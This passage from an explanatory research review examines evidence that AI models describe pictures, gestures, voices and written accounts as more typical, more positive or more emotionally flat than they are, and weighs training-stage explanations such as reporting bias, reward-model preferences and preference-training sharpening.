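| InternVL3.5 38B | 52.4% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 75.2% | 86.6% |

Accuracy improved mostly on the altered pictures. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, 16 examples raised accuracy by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose 15.1 points on altered pictures and fell 1.6 points on ordinary ones. If the examples had only taught the models how to format their answers, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture. The main results don't include a bias rate, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors were typical answers.

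The gain may occur because the examples lead a model to look more carefully, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. They found that after 16 examples, models gave more weight to the parts of the picture that showed the legs and less to the parts that identified the animal. Alternatively, the model may learn from the examples that unusual animals are common in this test.

The second explanation matters because "four" can be a sensible answer when the picture is hard to read. Suppose that one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and that a model distinguishes four legs from five correctly 95 per cent of the time. If it seems to see five legs, the probability that there really are five is

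0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 99,999)

or about 1 in 5,000. The model should assume that it has miscounted. But if half of the dogs in a test have five legs, the same glimpse makes five legs 95 per cent likely. Examples that include altered animals would tell the model to trust what it sees.

A model that relies on an unreliable reading should also make more mistakes about ordinary animals, and Qwen3-VL 32B did. With 16 examples, its accuracy rose by 33 points for altered animals and fell by 7 for ordinary ones. However, the warning in *CounterCount* also told models to expect unusual counts, and it had far less effect. Both explanations could be partly right.

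Examples helped less when the task was hard. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. When Wang and colleagues asked about drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, which have no typical number, examples raised accuracy for some numbers and lowered it for others. Examples can reduce a model's reliance on generic knowledge, but they don't reliably teach it to count.

### From counts to captions and reports

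None of the four studies tests free captions or summaries of what people have written. A question about legs directs the model to the unusual feature, which a request for a caption doesn't do. "A dog stands in a field" is true of a five-legged dog, but it is a typicality shift because it omits the extra leg. A model that answers "five" when asked might still write that caption, so good results on counting questions would be weak evidence of how a model writes captions.

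Poor results don't carry over directly to captions either. A model asked about legs has to give a number, but it can leave them out of a caption, so captions might contain fewer false statements and more omissions. *CounterCount* has an open-ended version in which accuracy on edited pictures was 46.8 per cent and the bias rate 39.3 per cent, almost the same as with four options. But the model only had to complete a sentence with the number and the name of the part. PriVE-Bench includes questions that call for a freer description, but its published averages combine them with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

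The bias should be weaker for written reports, because plain words like those in the cottage account are hard to misread, and because deaths in the family and miserable holidays are far more common than five-legged dogs. This expectation fits the earlier finding that models mostly retained what users had told them about their age or gender. The 39 per cent rate at which models replaced unusual features in pictures with typical ones may therefore not apply to unusual facts in written reports.

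The effect of familiar surroundings seems more likely to carry over to written accounts. Most of the cottage account could describe any wet holiday, just as most of the edited picture could come from any photograph of a puma. Researchers could test this by giving a model either the whole account or only the sentence about the seal. If recognising the kind of story has the same effect as recognising the animal, the model should describe the seal more accurately when given only that sentence.

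Whether an edit adds or removes something may also matter. In *CounterCount*, the bias rate was 64 to 67 per cent when the edit removed something, such as one of a dog's four legs, and 22 to 36 per cent when it added something. If models treat texts in the same way, they would be more likely to supply an expected event that a life story lacks, such as a recovery, than to leave out an unexpected one. The evidence from pictures is mixed, however, since the models in PriVE-Bench did better with missing parts (53 per cent correct) than with altered counts (17 per cent).

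Counting tests can't detect a positivity shift, because a fifth leg doesn't make a picture of a dog happier or sadder. Detecting one requires pictures whose emotion people have rated.

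## Emotions read from pictures, gestures and voices

In some tests of how models judge emotional material, such as a slumped posture or a photograph of a dead animal, the model picks a word like "sad" from a list. In others, it gives a number on a scale from very negative to very positive, which makes it easier to see how far and in which direction its judgment has shifted.

### Actors without faces

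*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models from early 2025 on 36 silent videos and 42 voice recordings of actors. The videos show the actors from the neck down, so the models had to rely on posture and movement. Each emotion had two clips, and the emotions included "happy", "angry", "unfriendly" and "kind". The researchers chose clips whose emotion 40 to 95 per cent of people had recognised in earlier studies, to avoid any that were nearly impossible or too easy.

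For each clip, the model chose among the emotion the actor was meant to show, four other emotions and "none of the above". It judged every clip 20 times without seeing its earlier answers. The human figures come from the earlier studies, in which people answered the same questions. The table shows how often people and models chose the right emotion.

| | Positive gestures | Negative gestures | Positive voices | Negative voices |
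| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 76% | 77% | 45% | 46% |
| Gemini 2 Pro (experimental) | 85% | 59% | 53% | 44% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 80% | 51% | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 53% | 36% | 38% |

Piterman and colleagues define positivity bias as higher accuracy for positive clips than for negative ones. By this measure, Gemini 2 Pro has a bias of 27 percentage points for gestures and 9 for voices, while people have almost none. They conclude that all three models showed the bias for both gestures and voices, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was slightly more accurate on negative voices than on positive ones.

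Each model judged negative gestures 400 times but saw only 20 such clips, so the differences are less certain than they would be with 400 separate clips. No model recognised "hurt", and excluding the two "hurt" clips would raise Gemini 2 Pro's accuracy for negative gestures from 59 to 65 per cent.

It is also unclear how much the voice test depended on tone. Piterman and colleagues describe the recordings as meaningless "pseudo-sentences", but *The EU-Emotion Voice Database* (Lassalle, Pigat and colleagues, 2018), the original account of the recordings, describes sentences of two to ten words, some with emotional meanings. The models may therefore have used the words as well as the tone.

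### Wrong, but not more cheerful

Most of the main confusions that Piterman and colleagues describe replace one negative emotion with another, so the accuracy gap isn't clear evidence of a positivity shift. They don't report in the article whether the models gave positive labels to negative clips more often than the reverse, but their supplement has full tables of the models' answers.

Lassalle and colleagues had British listeners rate the valence of the voice recordings from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The average ratings for each emotion give a rough idea of how much the wrong labels for gestures changed the valence.

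| Actor's emotion | Model's answer | Change in valence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afraid | Ashamed | +0.06 |
| Angry | Disgusted | 0.00 |
| Sad | Disgusted | −0.15 |
| Hurt | Unfriendly | +0.09 |
| Hurt | Surprised | +1.04 |
| Hurt | Happy | +1.12 |

Only the last two mistakes make the description much more positive. The "hurt" clips make up a tenth of the negative gesture trials, and some of the answers to them were "unfriendly". Gemini 2 Flash was wrong about 49 per cent of the negative gestures, so these clips explain only a small part of its errors. The article mentions no positive gesture that a model mistook for a negative one. The models may describe gestures as slightly more positive than they are, but the accuracy gap is a poor measure of this.

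A model can have such a gap without any positivity shift. Suppose it always recognises whether a gesture is positive or negative, then guesses among the options that match. If negative clips come with three negative options and positive clips with two positive ones, the model will be right 33 per cent of the time for negative clips and 50 per cent for positive ones, without ever calling a negative gesture positive.

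People did equally well with positive and negative gestures, so the negative questions weren't harder for everyone. The models seem to have had particular trouble telling negative emotions apart. This is a weakness, because a therapist, for example, would want to know whether a patient is afraid or ashamed. But a model that mistakes fear for shame isn't describing the patient's emotion as more positive than it is.

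The gap can also depend on which emotions a test includes. In *When Audio and Video Mislead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on two collections of filmed conversations. The first had only one label they counted as positive, "joy", and four negative labels. All three models were better at recognising joy, and one of them, Baichuan-Omni, was right 86 per cent of the time for joy and 17 per cent for the negative emotions. The second collection had two positive labels, "happy" and "excited", and three negative ones, and all three models were better at the negative emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised "happy" 66 per cent of the time but "excited" only 9 per cent. The collections differ in other ways too, and Kim and colleagues don't conclude that either kind of emotion is harder in general. But by Piterman and colleagues' definition, the same models would have a positivity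 bias on the first collection and a negativity bias on the second.

A model may also favour certain labels whatever the clip shows. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models consistently favoured some emotions over others when choosing between them, but some leaned positive and others negative or neutral. A model that often answers "joking" will score well on joking clips even if it is not good at recognising them.

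### Is preference training the cause?

Piterman and colleagues suggest that preference training is the most likely cause, because it rewards agreeable answers. They suggest that a shortage of subtle negative expressions in the training data also contributes. They note that the gap was largest in the two Gemini 2 models, which they say had more preference training, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no gap for voices.

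This is weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an 11-point gap for gestures. The confusions don't fit the explanation well either. If reward models favour positive words, a model trained with them should call a sad person "happy" rather than "disgusted", which is no more positive than "sad".

Piterman and colleagues recommend comparing models before and after preference training. Marks and Vollberg (2026) report preliminary evidence of this kind in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose small sums of money, from −50 to +50. Eight of nine fully trained models generally rated gains more strongly than equal losses. So did a Llama model that had only been pretrained, which gave about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Money is very different from gestures, but the result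 suggests that a model can lean toward the positive before any preference training.

### Pictures rated from 0 to 100

Alrasheed, Alghihab and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images*, had GPT-4 Turbo rate 730 pictures from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). They averaged ten answers for each picture and compared the results with ratings from 60 psychology students. The positive pictures show babies, young animals and nature, the neutral ones show mostly objects, and the "human concerns" ones show violations of human rights.

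The model also described each picture in answer to "What's in this image?" and rated the emotion again from the description alone. The table shows the average ratings when the prompt included no example ratings.

| Pictures | People | GPT-4, from the picture | GPT-4, from its description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 89.6 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Neutral | 55.8 | 50.1 | 56.2 |
| Snakes | 41.5 | 36.2 | 39.2 |
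| Spiders | 35.1 | 31.2 | 35.0 |
| Human concerns | 28.0 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| Animal mistreatment | 21.3 | 26.9 | 34.3 |
| All | 44.5 | 41.7 | 47.4 |

People rated positive pictures 89.6 and pictures of animal mistreatment 21.3, a gap of 68.3 points. GPT-4 rated them 75.8 and 26.9, a gap of 48.9 points, which is 28 per cent smaller. This is flattening, because GPT-4 rated the cruel pictures higher than people did and the happy ones lower. A general positivity shift would not have lowered the ratings of happy pictures by 14 points, or the overall average by 3.

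GPT-4 rated the pictures of snakes and spiders more negatively than people did, and its ratings varied less from picture to picture. The standard deviation of the snake ratings was 11.2 for people and 5.9 for GPT-4, and for spiders it was 11.4 and 4.8. GPT-4 may have been rating snakes in general more than the particular snake in the picture, which would be a typicality shift. Its ratings of cruelty and human rights violations were about as spread out as people's but higher on average, so the change within these categories looks more like a positivity shift.

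Some of the high ratings came from GPT-4 misreading the picture. It mistook a burn around a child's mouth for food, wrote that a man chained to a pole was "pretending", and described dead sheep as lying close together. Alrasheed and colleagues found such errors in fewer than 2 per cent of the pictures (at most 14). Even if all 14 showed cruelty or human rights violations and each error raised the rating by 50 points, they would add only about 3 points to the average for those 229 pictures. The actual rise was 6.4 points, so misreadings probably don't explain all of it.

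The ratings from descriptions are more relevant to how models caption pictures. They were higher than the ratings from the pictures in every category, and those for human concerns pictures rose the most, to 45.9, which is close to neutral. Even the ratings of happy pictures rose, though they should have dropped toward the middle if words only had less emotional force than pictures. This suggests that the descriptions made the ratings more positive as well as flattening them. But people did not rate the descriptions, so part of the rise could come from how GPT-4 rates text.

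### How a correlation of 0.87 can hide flattening

GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, and Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that the model closely approximates human ratings. But correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings follow a rising straight line, whatever its slope. If a model's rating were always 10 + 0.7 × the human rating, pictures that people rate at 20, 50 and 90 would get 24, 45 and 73. The correlation would be a perfect 1, although the range would have shrunk from 70 points to 49.

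To find the slope of the line, as defined earlier, one also needs the standard deviations, which were 25.2 for people and 19.0 for GPT-4:

slope = correlation × (model's standard deviation / people's standard deviation)

This gives a slope of 0.87 × 19.0 / 25.2, or about 0.66, and the two overall averages then give an intercept of about 12.5. On this line, a picture that people rate at about 36 keeps its rating, while more negative pictures get higher ratings and more positive pictures get lower ones. Random variation in the students' ratings would make the slope look somewhat too low, but it can't explain the differences between averages of more than a hundred pictures.

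The average size of the error, 10.5 points, also does not show the flattening, because it counts ratings that are too high and too low the same way.

GPT-4 might also have interpreted the pictures much as people did but avoided the ends of the scale because it was unfamiliar with it. That may explain some of the flattening for positive pictures, but it is a poor explanation for the pictures of animal mistreatment and human concerns. When the researchers first showed it 14 pictures with their human ratings, its average rating for positive pictures rose from 75.8 to 83.0, much closer to people's. But its averages also rose for animal mistreatment, from 26.9 to 30.3, and for human concerns, from 35.4 to 40.1, moving further from people's ratings.

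Having models rate several pictures in one prompt would be another way to test this. Marks and Vollberg found that models' ratings of sums of money rose steeply for small sums and then levelled off when each sum was in a separate prompt, but were nearly proportional to the amount when all the sums were in one prompt.

A high correlation can also hide exaggeration. In Romeo and Testolin (2025), *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, GPT-4o rated how strongly pictures evoked six emotions, including fear and sadness. Its ratings had correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 with human ratings but were often higher, especially for pictures that evoked strong reactions. This is the opposite of flattening, though it concerns the strength of single emotions rather than overall valence. Romeo and Testolin found it with a *Bland–Altman plot*, which shows the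 difference between two ratings of each picture against their average.

### Telling flattening from a positivity shift

As with the holiday summaries, a study that uses only negative sources can't distinguish flattening from a positivity shift. A study needs negative, neutral and positive sources. It must rate each source and the model's output on the same scale and report whether each group's ratings rose or fell. Some of the positive sources should be only mildly positive, because the output can't score much higher than a picture that people rate at 95.

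A study that uses labels should count mistakes in both directions and offer "neutral" as an answer to every question, since a model that flattens emotions would often choose it. Piterman and colleagues included only two neutral gesture clips and two neutral voice clips, and left them out of the main comparison. Judging from their totals, all three models recognised the neutral gestures every time, but Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro never recognised the neutral voices. Flattening wouldn't make a model label a neutral voice as emotional, though two recordings are very little evidence.

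The gesture and picture studies can't be pooled into one estimate of positivity bias, because one found a 27-point gap in accuracy and the other a 5.6-point rise in valence. Calling a sad person disgusted lowers a model's accuracy without making its description more positive, whereas a valence rating changes only if the judgment becomes more positive or more negative.

The standards of comparison also differ. For gestures, the right answer was the emotion the actor was meant to show, and people got it wrong almost a quarter of the time. For pictures, the standard was people's average rating of how the picture affected them. To make the results comparable, researchers could have people and models rate the valence of the gesture clips from 0 to 100.

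## Where the pull toward the typical and the positive comes from

A language model learns first from a large body of text, then from example answers, and then usually from people's preferences. Researchers have blamed each of these stages for descriptions that are too typical or too positive, and the prompt can also contribute. Most of the evidence is indirect, because few studies change one stage of a model's training and check how its descriptions of the same inputs change.

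### Green bananas

*Reporting bias* is the tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in 2013 that it distorts the picture of the world that a program learns from text. For example, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues note in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) that "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

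Suppose that 95 of every 100 bananas are yellow and 5 are green, and that writers mention the colour of 2 per cent of the yellow ones and 60 per cent of the green ones. That gives 1.9 mentions of yellow and 3 of green, so 61 per cent of the mentions are of green. A model that reproduced these frequencies would often describe ripe bananas as green. It would likewise add unusual details, such as a dead seal, to accounts of ordinary holidays. Reporting bias should therefore push descriptions away from the typical.

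Liu and colleagues cite Shwartz and Choi, who found in 2020 that small models overestimate how often rare events happen. They also asked RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, what colour most bananas are, and its first choice was green.

Liu and colleagues then tested larger models on 521 objects. People had already judged how common each of 11 colours was for each object, and the models had to pick the most typical colour. The table also shows the results for the 198 objects that have a single typical colour, such as carrots. The PaLM and GPT-3 models saw five worked examples first.

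| Source of the answer | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word counts from Google's books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa (0.3 billion parameters) | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 58.2% | 73.2% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 63.1% | 82.3% |

The small model did about as well as counting words, and the largest ones did nearly twice as well. As PaLM grew, its answers also moved closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the word counts. Liu and colleagues can't say how the large models did this. They suggest that writers may use words like "most" mainly with typical colours, so that a question about "most bananas" leads the model to the right answer. The prompt also mattered, since the largest PaLM model scored only 42.6 per cent without the five examples.

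Knowing that most bananas are yellow helps a model answer a question about most bananas. This knowledge becomes a problem only when the model applies it to a particular green banana, and the colour study doesn't include any particular bananas. The study therefore shows that large models have the generic knowledge that a typicality shift requires, but not that they misuse it. The best evidence of misuse is still the leg-counting experiment, in which a model's accuracy rose when Wang and colleagues stopped it from using its internal representation of the animal.

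### Positive words

People also use more positive words than negative ones, as Dodds and colleagues documented in 2015. Marks and Vollberg point out that in experience, by contrast, bad events usually affect people more than good ones. They suggest that a model that learns about feelings from text could pick up the language's positive bias.

Their main evidence is the Llama model mentioned earlier, which had no preference training and still rated winning money more strongly than losing it. On their fitted scale, gains scored 36.9 and losses 28.3, a gap of 8.6 points. For the nine fully trained models, the gap ranged from −1.3 to +24.3. If preference training were the main cause, Llama's gap should be near the bottom of this range, but it is well inside it.

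The comparison is rough, however. The untrained model answered an earlier version of the questions, and its provider withdrew it before the main study. Nobody tested a fully trained version of the same model. The closest relative in the study, a smaller Llama, had the gap of −1.3. For that model, small losses scored higher than small gains, but large gains scored higher than large losses.

The lean also depended on context. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, the difference between gains and losses disappeared for one model and reversed for the other. This resembles a default that a model uses when it has little information, like the positive default suggested for hotels with few reviews. The woman's account of her week at the cottage contains plenty of information, so the frequency of positive words is a weak explanation for a cheerful summary of it.

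### When raters prefer familiar text

Preference training could strengthen a model's existing lean. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text, partly because it is easier to read and seems more believable. They call this *typicality bias*, a term that refers to the raters' judgments, not to a model's descriptions.

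Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer as

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability)

The reference probability is how likely the model was to write this answer to this prompt before preference training. The weight α says how much raters reward familiarity. Developers train the model to earn a high reward, but they also penalise it for moving away from the reference model, so that it doesn't start to write nonsense that happens to score well. The training tries to maximise

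average reward − β × distance from the reference model

where β is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's answers. The best possible solution to this problem has a known form:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities must still add up to 1. Substituting the reward into this formula gives a factor of exp(α × log(reference probability) / β), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The result is

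new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

If raters don't care about familiarity, α is 0 and the exponent is 1. If they do, the exponent is above 1 and answers that were already likely become even more likely, an effect called *sharpening*.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether a model without preference training assigned a higher probability to the answer rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57, give or take 0.07, using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more probable had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

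Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, so some of the 0.57 may reflect quality.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often models without preference training gave a higher probability to the answer raters had preferred, using four collections of comparisons. Agreement by chance would be 50 per cent. Agreement was 56 to 62 per cent for three collections but only 52 to 56 per cent for the fourth, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters' preference for familiar text may therefore be weaker for summaries than for other answers.

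### From 60 per cent to 94

Suppose two descriptions of a source are equally good, and the reference model writes one 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. The ratio between the two probabilities rises from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the model now writes the first description 94 per cent of the time.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. This mismatch affects the size of the effect. If both descriptions are 50 tokens long, the average is one fiftieth of the total, and the exponent becomes 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 50), or about 1.11. The first description then rises from 60 per cent to just 61. The direction of the effect is the same, but the measured α doesn't support a jump as large as the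 one to 94 per cent for texts of this length.

Even strong sharpening makes the summary of an atypical source less faithful only if the reference model already leans toward the typical version. The reference probabilities depend on the prompt, which includes the source. If a model has just read "I would not go again", the most probable summary may well be that the writer disliked the holiday. With an exponent of 6.7, a model that wrote this accurate summary 60 per cent of the time before sharpening would write it 94 per cent of the time afterwards.

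Sharpening alone only reduces variety, which is a different error. Zhang and colleagues' theory can explain a shift toward the typical only if the model has a bias before preference training that the training then amplifies, such as a tendency to describe dogs as having four legs.

Raters must also find the two descriptions equally good. Suppose the reference model writes a cheerful summary 60 per cent of the time and an accurate one 40 per cent. With the exponent of 6.7, the accurate summary would need a quality advantage of 0.1 × 6.7 × log(1.5), or about 0.27, to become as likely as the cheerful one. If familiarity had no effect on raters, this small advantage would lead them to choose the accurate summary in 57 per cent of comparisons.

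Raters could easily give accuracy that much weight for the cottage account, which takes less than a minute to read, but they are less likely to do so for a 3,000-word life story. A rater who skims the interview may not notice that the summary leaves out the brother's death, and will then judge the two summaries mainly on how well they read. If so, preference training should do the most damage where sources are long and the errors are omissions, though nobody appears to have tested this.

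### More variety on request

Zhang and colleagues base a practical remedy on their theory. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of just one joke. The table shows the average diversity of the results across the models they tested, on a scale where 0 means all the texts have the same meaning and 100 is the maximum.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
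| One text at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of texts | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

So the models could still produce varied texts after preference training, but much of the gain came from asking for a list, especially for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that asking a model for all its answers in one prompt produced a more varied set than asking for one or two at a time.

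The remedy is also weak evidence about the cause, because a model asked for five different jokes should write different jokes whether its usual lack of variety comes from raters, example answers or something else. None of these tasks involves describing a source. A list of five summaries of the cottage week might include an accurate one, but the user would still have to know which it was.

### The stage at which writing becomes predictable

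If the main cause is that raters prefer familiar text, models' writing should become more predictable during preference training. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. The copies wrote 1,389 very short stories, and a model from the other family scored how predictable each word was.

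The models' stories became less surprising mainly during training on example answers, which came before preference training. After training on example answers, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2 per cent less surprising than before, and Zephyr's were 24.9 per cent less. After preference training, the figures were 7.0 and 24.0 per cent, so the stories had become slightly more surprising again.

Preference training did have an effect when Nik Khah and Bahreini measured familiarity within each model family. They compared how well the family's fully trained model and its original model predicted a story. By this measure, OLMo-2's stories became more familiar after training on example answers, then rose in familiarity again by a slightly smaller amount after preference training. During preference training, the stories became more typical of the family's own writing but no easier for an outside model to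 predict. Similarly, the rewritten student essays became more like one another but no more like what students write.

Other evidence puts the loss of variety at a different stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a result in which training on example answers preserved variety, but *direct preference optimisation*, a form of preference training that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced it. After that preference training, all of a model's answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in one test.

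The disagreement may reflect differences between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some model families lost the most variety during training on example answers and others lost the most during preference training.

Skobelev and colleagues also show that training on examples can restore variety. They measured how often two answers to the same survey question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers vary as much as people's, and 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices. Three of their four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on enough real survey answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, some models started with too much variety, and training corrected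 that too. Low variety therefore depends heavily on whose answers language models copy, and is not an unavoidable result of how they learn.

Skobelev and colleagues summarise the finding closest to flattening, which comes from Kirk and colleagues (2024). Preference training made summaries of the same text less varied and also made summaries of different texts more alike. The second effect didn't appear when the models followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues measured variety in wording and meaning, so the result doesn't show whether the summaries also became more neutral or more positive.

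Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which could make the problem worse if the models also prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of this. They asked a model and trained copies of it which of two stories was better, and no copy's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than the original model's. With only ten story prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of up to about five points for the pairs that differed most. The trained copies were more influenced by the stories' length and order than the original was.

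### Do reward models like positive words?

Raters could also favour cheerful text whether or not it is familiar. This preference would then show up in the reward model, which turns their judgments into scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models have about 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code.

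The highest-scoring answers from one small model included "love", "wonder", "hope" and "joy", and the lowest included "killers" and "massacres". The reward models also distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones, and they overvalued common words.

Even a reward model with no general bias toward positive words would give similar scores, because the question asks for something great, and "love" is a sensible answer while "massacres" is not. When Christian and colleagues asked a negative question instead, the pattern reversed, and the models distinguished more finely between negative words. This suggests the scores depend on what the question asks for. A reward model might therefore score "she was miserable" highly as part of an accurate summary of a miserable week.

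The preference for common words is more relevant to a typicality shift because it fits Zhang and colleagues' account. But it concerns single-token answers, and a summary made entirely of common words can still report something very unusual, such as a woman sitting beside a dead seal.

Christian and colleagues also found that the reward models gave low scores to words for some groups, including "Black people" and "Jews". They suggest that training against harmful content may be responsible. If the same happens in longer texts, a model could learn to avoid naming the group a story is about and use a vaguer word instead. This could explain the change from "ableism" to "discrimination" in the thematic analysis, though there is no direct evidence that it does.

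The ten reward models also differed a good deal from one another, even those from the same developer. Preference training may therefore encourage different tones in different models.

### Does the penalty make summaries neutral?

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, give the most direct account of how training could flatten tone. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, then measured the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores, which is lower when the summaries are closer in tone. They attribute the flattening to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which here is the model after training on example answers.

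| Training | Penalty β | Sentiment variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example answers only | None | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.073 |

The summaries lost 12 per cent of their variance with the weakest penalty and 65 per cent with the strongest, the opposite of what the formula for the best solution implies. In that formula, a very large β makes exp(reward / β) nearly 1 for every answer, which leaves the reference probabilities almost unchanged. A stronger penalty should therefore keep the model closer to the reference model, whose variance was 0.210. Direct preference optimisation showed the same pattern, with variance falling from 0.168 to 0.141 as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

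Skobelev and colleagues cite work by GX-Chen and colleagues showing that a model can end up with a narrow range of answers despite the penalty. In principle, the range of sentiment could also shrink before it recovers as β increases. But Krasitskii and colleagues argue that the penalty itself suppresses emotional words. That seems unlikely, because a penalty for leaving the reference model shouldn't remove emotion that the reference model expresses.

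Their other evidence for this claim also has a problem. They traced the changes in training to the reward, the penalty and a third component that limits the size of each update, and report that the penalty accounts for about 82 per cent of the negative influence on emotional words. But in their table, each component's positive and negative shares add up to 1, so 82 per cent is the share of the penalty's own influence that was negative. The share was 58 per cent for the reward and 75 per cent for the third component. These figures don't show how much each component contributed to the total negative influence.

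The results by language are also hard to reconcile with the text's claim that Finnish and Hungarian lost more sentiment than other languages. After training, the variance was 0.163 for Finnish and 0.175 for Hungarian, compared with 0.121 for English, so the Finnish and Hungarian summaries kept a wider range of tone. Finnish could still have lost more if it had started much higher (above 0.28 if English started at 0.210), but the paper gives no starting values for individual languages. Similarly, summaries in the model's own words supposedly lost the most sentiment, but their variance was 0.208, compared with 0.142 for summaries made of sentences copied from the source.

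Three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and found those written after reinforcement learning more neutral, which gives some support to the general idea of flattening. But the paper shouldn't count as evidence that the penalty is responsible until someone repeats the experiment and explains the reversed pattern.

### Learning from descriptions that models wrote

The example answers that models learn from may already contain the bias, because other models often write them. An early case is LLark, a 2023 model that describes short music clips. Gardner, Durand and colleagues (*LLARK*, 2024) built it from an audio encoder and a Llama 2 chat model that had gone through preference training, then trained it on about 1.2 million questions and answers, most of which versions of ChatGPT had written.

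ChatGPT wrote about the music from its tags, tempo, key and chords, without access to the audio, much as a model writes a persona from a few census facts. It had to fill in the other details from generic knowledge. LLark then learned to produce such text from the audio.

Gardner and colleagues list "chatbot bias" among LLark's faults, by which they mean descriptions that are positive and wordy but could apply to almost anything. One example is "a unique and vibrant sound that is both energetic and catchy". They suggest that the tone came from Llama 2's preference training and from the text ChatGPT wrote.

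The LLark paper doesn't test either explanation. It compares LLark with a version trained with a different language model, but only on questions with definite answers, such as the tempo or the instruments. Comparing the tone of the two models' descriptions would have been a first step toward separating the explanations, and training the same model on captions written by musicians would have separated them further.

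LLark also described music as more typical than it was. It gave the tempo of one track as 120 beats per minute, when the true tempo was about 139. Gardner and colleagues note that 120 was not especially common in LLark's own training data, and suspect that its underlying language model had learned 120 as a usual tempo during pretraining. LLark was generally good at identifying tempo when asked only for that. It did worse in a longer text, just as the models that recognised a doctor's uncertainty dropped it when rewriting the note.

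LLark's strangest errors came from recordings that were barely music. It described a Christmas jingle made of burps and farts, with a bell in the background, as "a dynamic and energetic piece of music" with drums and synthesizers, and a recording of birdsong and bells as a piece for piano, cello and synthesizer.

A lack of information is a plausible cause in these cases, unlike when the input is a clear written account. The audio encoder had been trained only on music, so its output may have contained little that would identify a burp.

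LLark is old, and its developers intended it only for research. But the same process could affect any model that learns to describe things from text that another model wrote. If the first model leaves painful events out of its summaries, a second model trained on those summaries learns to leave them out too. This could also be one reason OLMo-2's and Zephyr's stories became more predictable before any preference training.

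### Prompts that invite a hopeful reading

Some of the positivity comes from the prompts, as with the request for core values in Subbiah and colleagues' study of life stories. A prompt can also interact with preference training. Suppose a neutral question leads the reference model to write a hopeful summary 40 per cent of the time, and a question about core values raises this to 60 per cent. With the exponent of 6.7 from the worked example, the sharpened model would write the hopeful summary 6 per cent of the time for the neutral question and 94 per cent for the question about core values. With the exponent of 1.11, the figures would be 39 and 61 per cent. The effect of a request's wording may therefore depend on how strongly training has sharpened the model.

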